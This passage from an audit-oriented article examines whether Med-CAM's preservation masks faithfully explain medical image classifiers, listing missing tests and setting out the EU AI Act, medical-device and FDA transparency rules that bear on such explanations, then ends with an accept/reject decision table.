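This target is above the original score whenever the cross-entropy has any weight and *p* is below 1. The formula also works with more than two classes. Applied to the weights printed in *EXP-CAM*, it gives the following targets:

| Photograph | Original score | Target from the two terms | Reported score after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
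| Courgette | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Jackfruit | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Window shade | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Apples | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Basketball | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

All five reported scores lie between the original score and the target, and three are within 0.05 of the target. An exact match would be surprising because the other terms also affect the result. Med-CAM's weights are unknown, but a cross-entropy weight three times the KL weight would give average targets of 0.96 for the breast slides and 0.94 for the skin lesions, very close to what Suhail and colleagues report. Other combinations could produce the same rises, so this doesn't reveal the actual weights, but it does show that the rises aren't evidence that the masks found the right region.

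The same mechanism can make a wrong answer look more certain. In one example from *EXP-CAM*, the classifier mistook a photographed charger for a radio, with a score of 0.28. After masking, the confidence was 0.91, presumably still for "radio", since the objective preserves whatever label the classifier gave. The score for a false melanoma diagnosis could rise in the same way, and a clinician who saw the higher score might take it as confirmation.

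### The claim of faithfulness

Suhail and colleagues say the masks "faithfully replicate the model's prediction" and are guaranteed to preserve the original diagnosis. A weighted sum can't guarantee this, because the optimiser may change the label to get a smaller mask. They don't report how often the label stayed the same, which could have shown that such changes are rare.

The rise in confidence is also evidence against exact replication. If the classifier responded to the masked image just as it did to the full one, its average confidence on the skin lesions would still be 75%. The classifier is behaving differently even if the label is the same, and a user can't tell from the mask which evidence against the diagnosis was removed.

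Most of the remaining evidence is visual. The paper shows masks for 12 images from four datasets. It doesn't state how many images the average confidences cover or how much the confidences varied. Its only comparison is a visual one with Grad-CAM on skin lesions, where Grad-CAM's maps spread into the surrounding skin. This spread may be a flaw in Grad-CAM, but the surrounding skin could also have affected the classifier, so a mask that stays on the lesion isn't necessarily more faithful.

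For one healthy brain slice, the preservation mask kept the outer boundary of the brain and the tissue in the centre. The label "no tumour" means that no tumour appears anywhere, and no small region can show that. A preservation mask for a healthy scan may therefore keep almost any tissue that doesn't look like a tumour.

An auditor would want to see these missing tests:

- repeated searches with new seeds, since the mask network starts from scratch each time
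- masks for a classifier with random parameters
- deletion of the marked region, compared with a control region of the same shape
- an infill that was not part of the objective
- a planted shortcut, and a sweep of the individual weights

An auditor should also test the claim that the masks are minimal. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, had already proposed a different, gradient-free way to find minimal regions that preserve a classifier's decision. If such a method could shrink a Med-CAM mask further without changing the label, the mask would not be minimal.

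The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper on its 2026 site as *Med-Cam*, with the same abstract. As of October 2026, there appears to be no revised version with these tests and no published reply.

### What regulators require

No major regulation or guidance in the EU or the United States appears to require proof that an explanation is faithful. The EU AI Act comes closest. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible must be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Barbosa and colleagues note that explanation methods may help a vendor comply.

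An auditor could reasonably argue that a misleading mask makes correct interpretation harder and so conflicts with both articles. But a vendor might also comply by providing clear instructions and performance figures without a mask.

These duties don't apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, a starting date postponed by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), the delay gives manufacturers another 12 months, and the duties cover devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale.

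The Omnibus removed machinery, but not medical devices, from the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The final text leaves some room for this, because the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It may then limit particular duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

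Many products may avoid the duties for years. If a manufacturer puts a classifier on the market before the starting date, the high-risk rules apply to that model, including units sold later, only after a significant change to its design. Manufacturers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A hospital that buys an older model in 2029 should therefore not assume that anyone has checked it against Article 13.

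Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI systems they use, although the Omnibus clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Teaching radiologists what a mask can and can't show would be a sensible part of this.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation contains no specific test for explanations either. It requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use, and it prohibits misleading claims about a device's performance. If a vendor advertises that a mask shows why the classifier made a diagnosis, an auditor can cite these rules when asking for evidence. The law may change again, because the Commission proposed revising the regulation in December 2025. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices.

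In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators issued guiding principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, when available, the logic behind its output. They are not binding and include no test of whether a heatmap reflects the model. A CE mark or FDA clearance is therefore not evidence that a product's masks are faithful.

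### The decision

An auditor can approve a method for limited uses, such as developers' debugging, where a single mask only has to suggest what to test next. For example, one mask in *EXP-CAM* marked a dog's leash as well as the dog, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate the two.

An auditor would reject Med-CAM as published because they can't reproduce its masks without the individual weights. If a developer chose and recorded new weights and ran the missing tests, the method might qualify for use in debugging. Showing the masks in a clinic would also require a study with clinicians.

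In the table, a single entry in the last row is enough for rejection.

| Decision | Documents | Test results | What the finding permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept for a stated use | Complete, and the users' version is the tested one | The method meets every criterion on the auditor's own images. If clinicians will see the masks, they also decide better with them, including when the classifier is wrong | That use only, with the tested classifier, settings and patient group |
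| Accept for developers' debugging only | Complete enough to rerun the search | The masks depend on the trained classifier and beat control regions, but they vary between seeds, miss some planted shortcuts or lack a study with clinicians | Searching many images for possible faults, then testing each one by editing the images |
| Reject | The vendor withholds the objective, the weights or the failed cases, or users have an untested version | The masks are about as similar for a randomised classifier as between seeds, their effect disappears with a new infill, or they often mark a planted shortcut that the classifier ignores | No use until the vendor fixes the problem and the auditor repeats the tests on new images |
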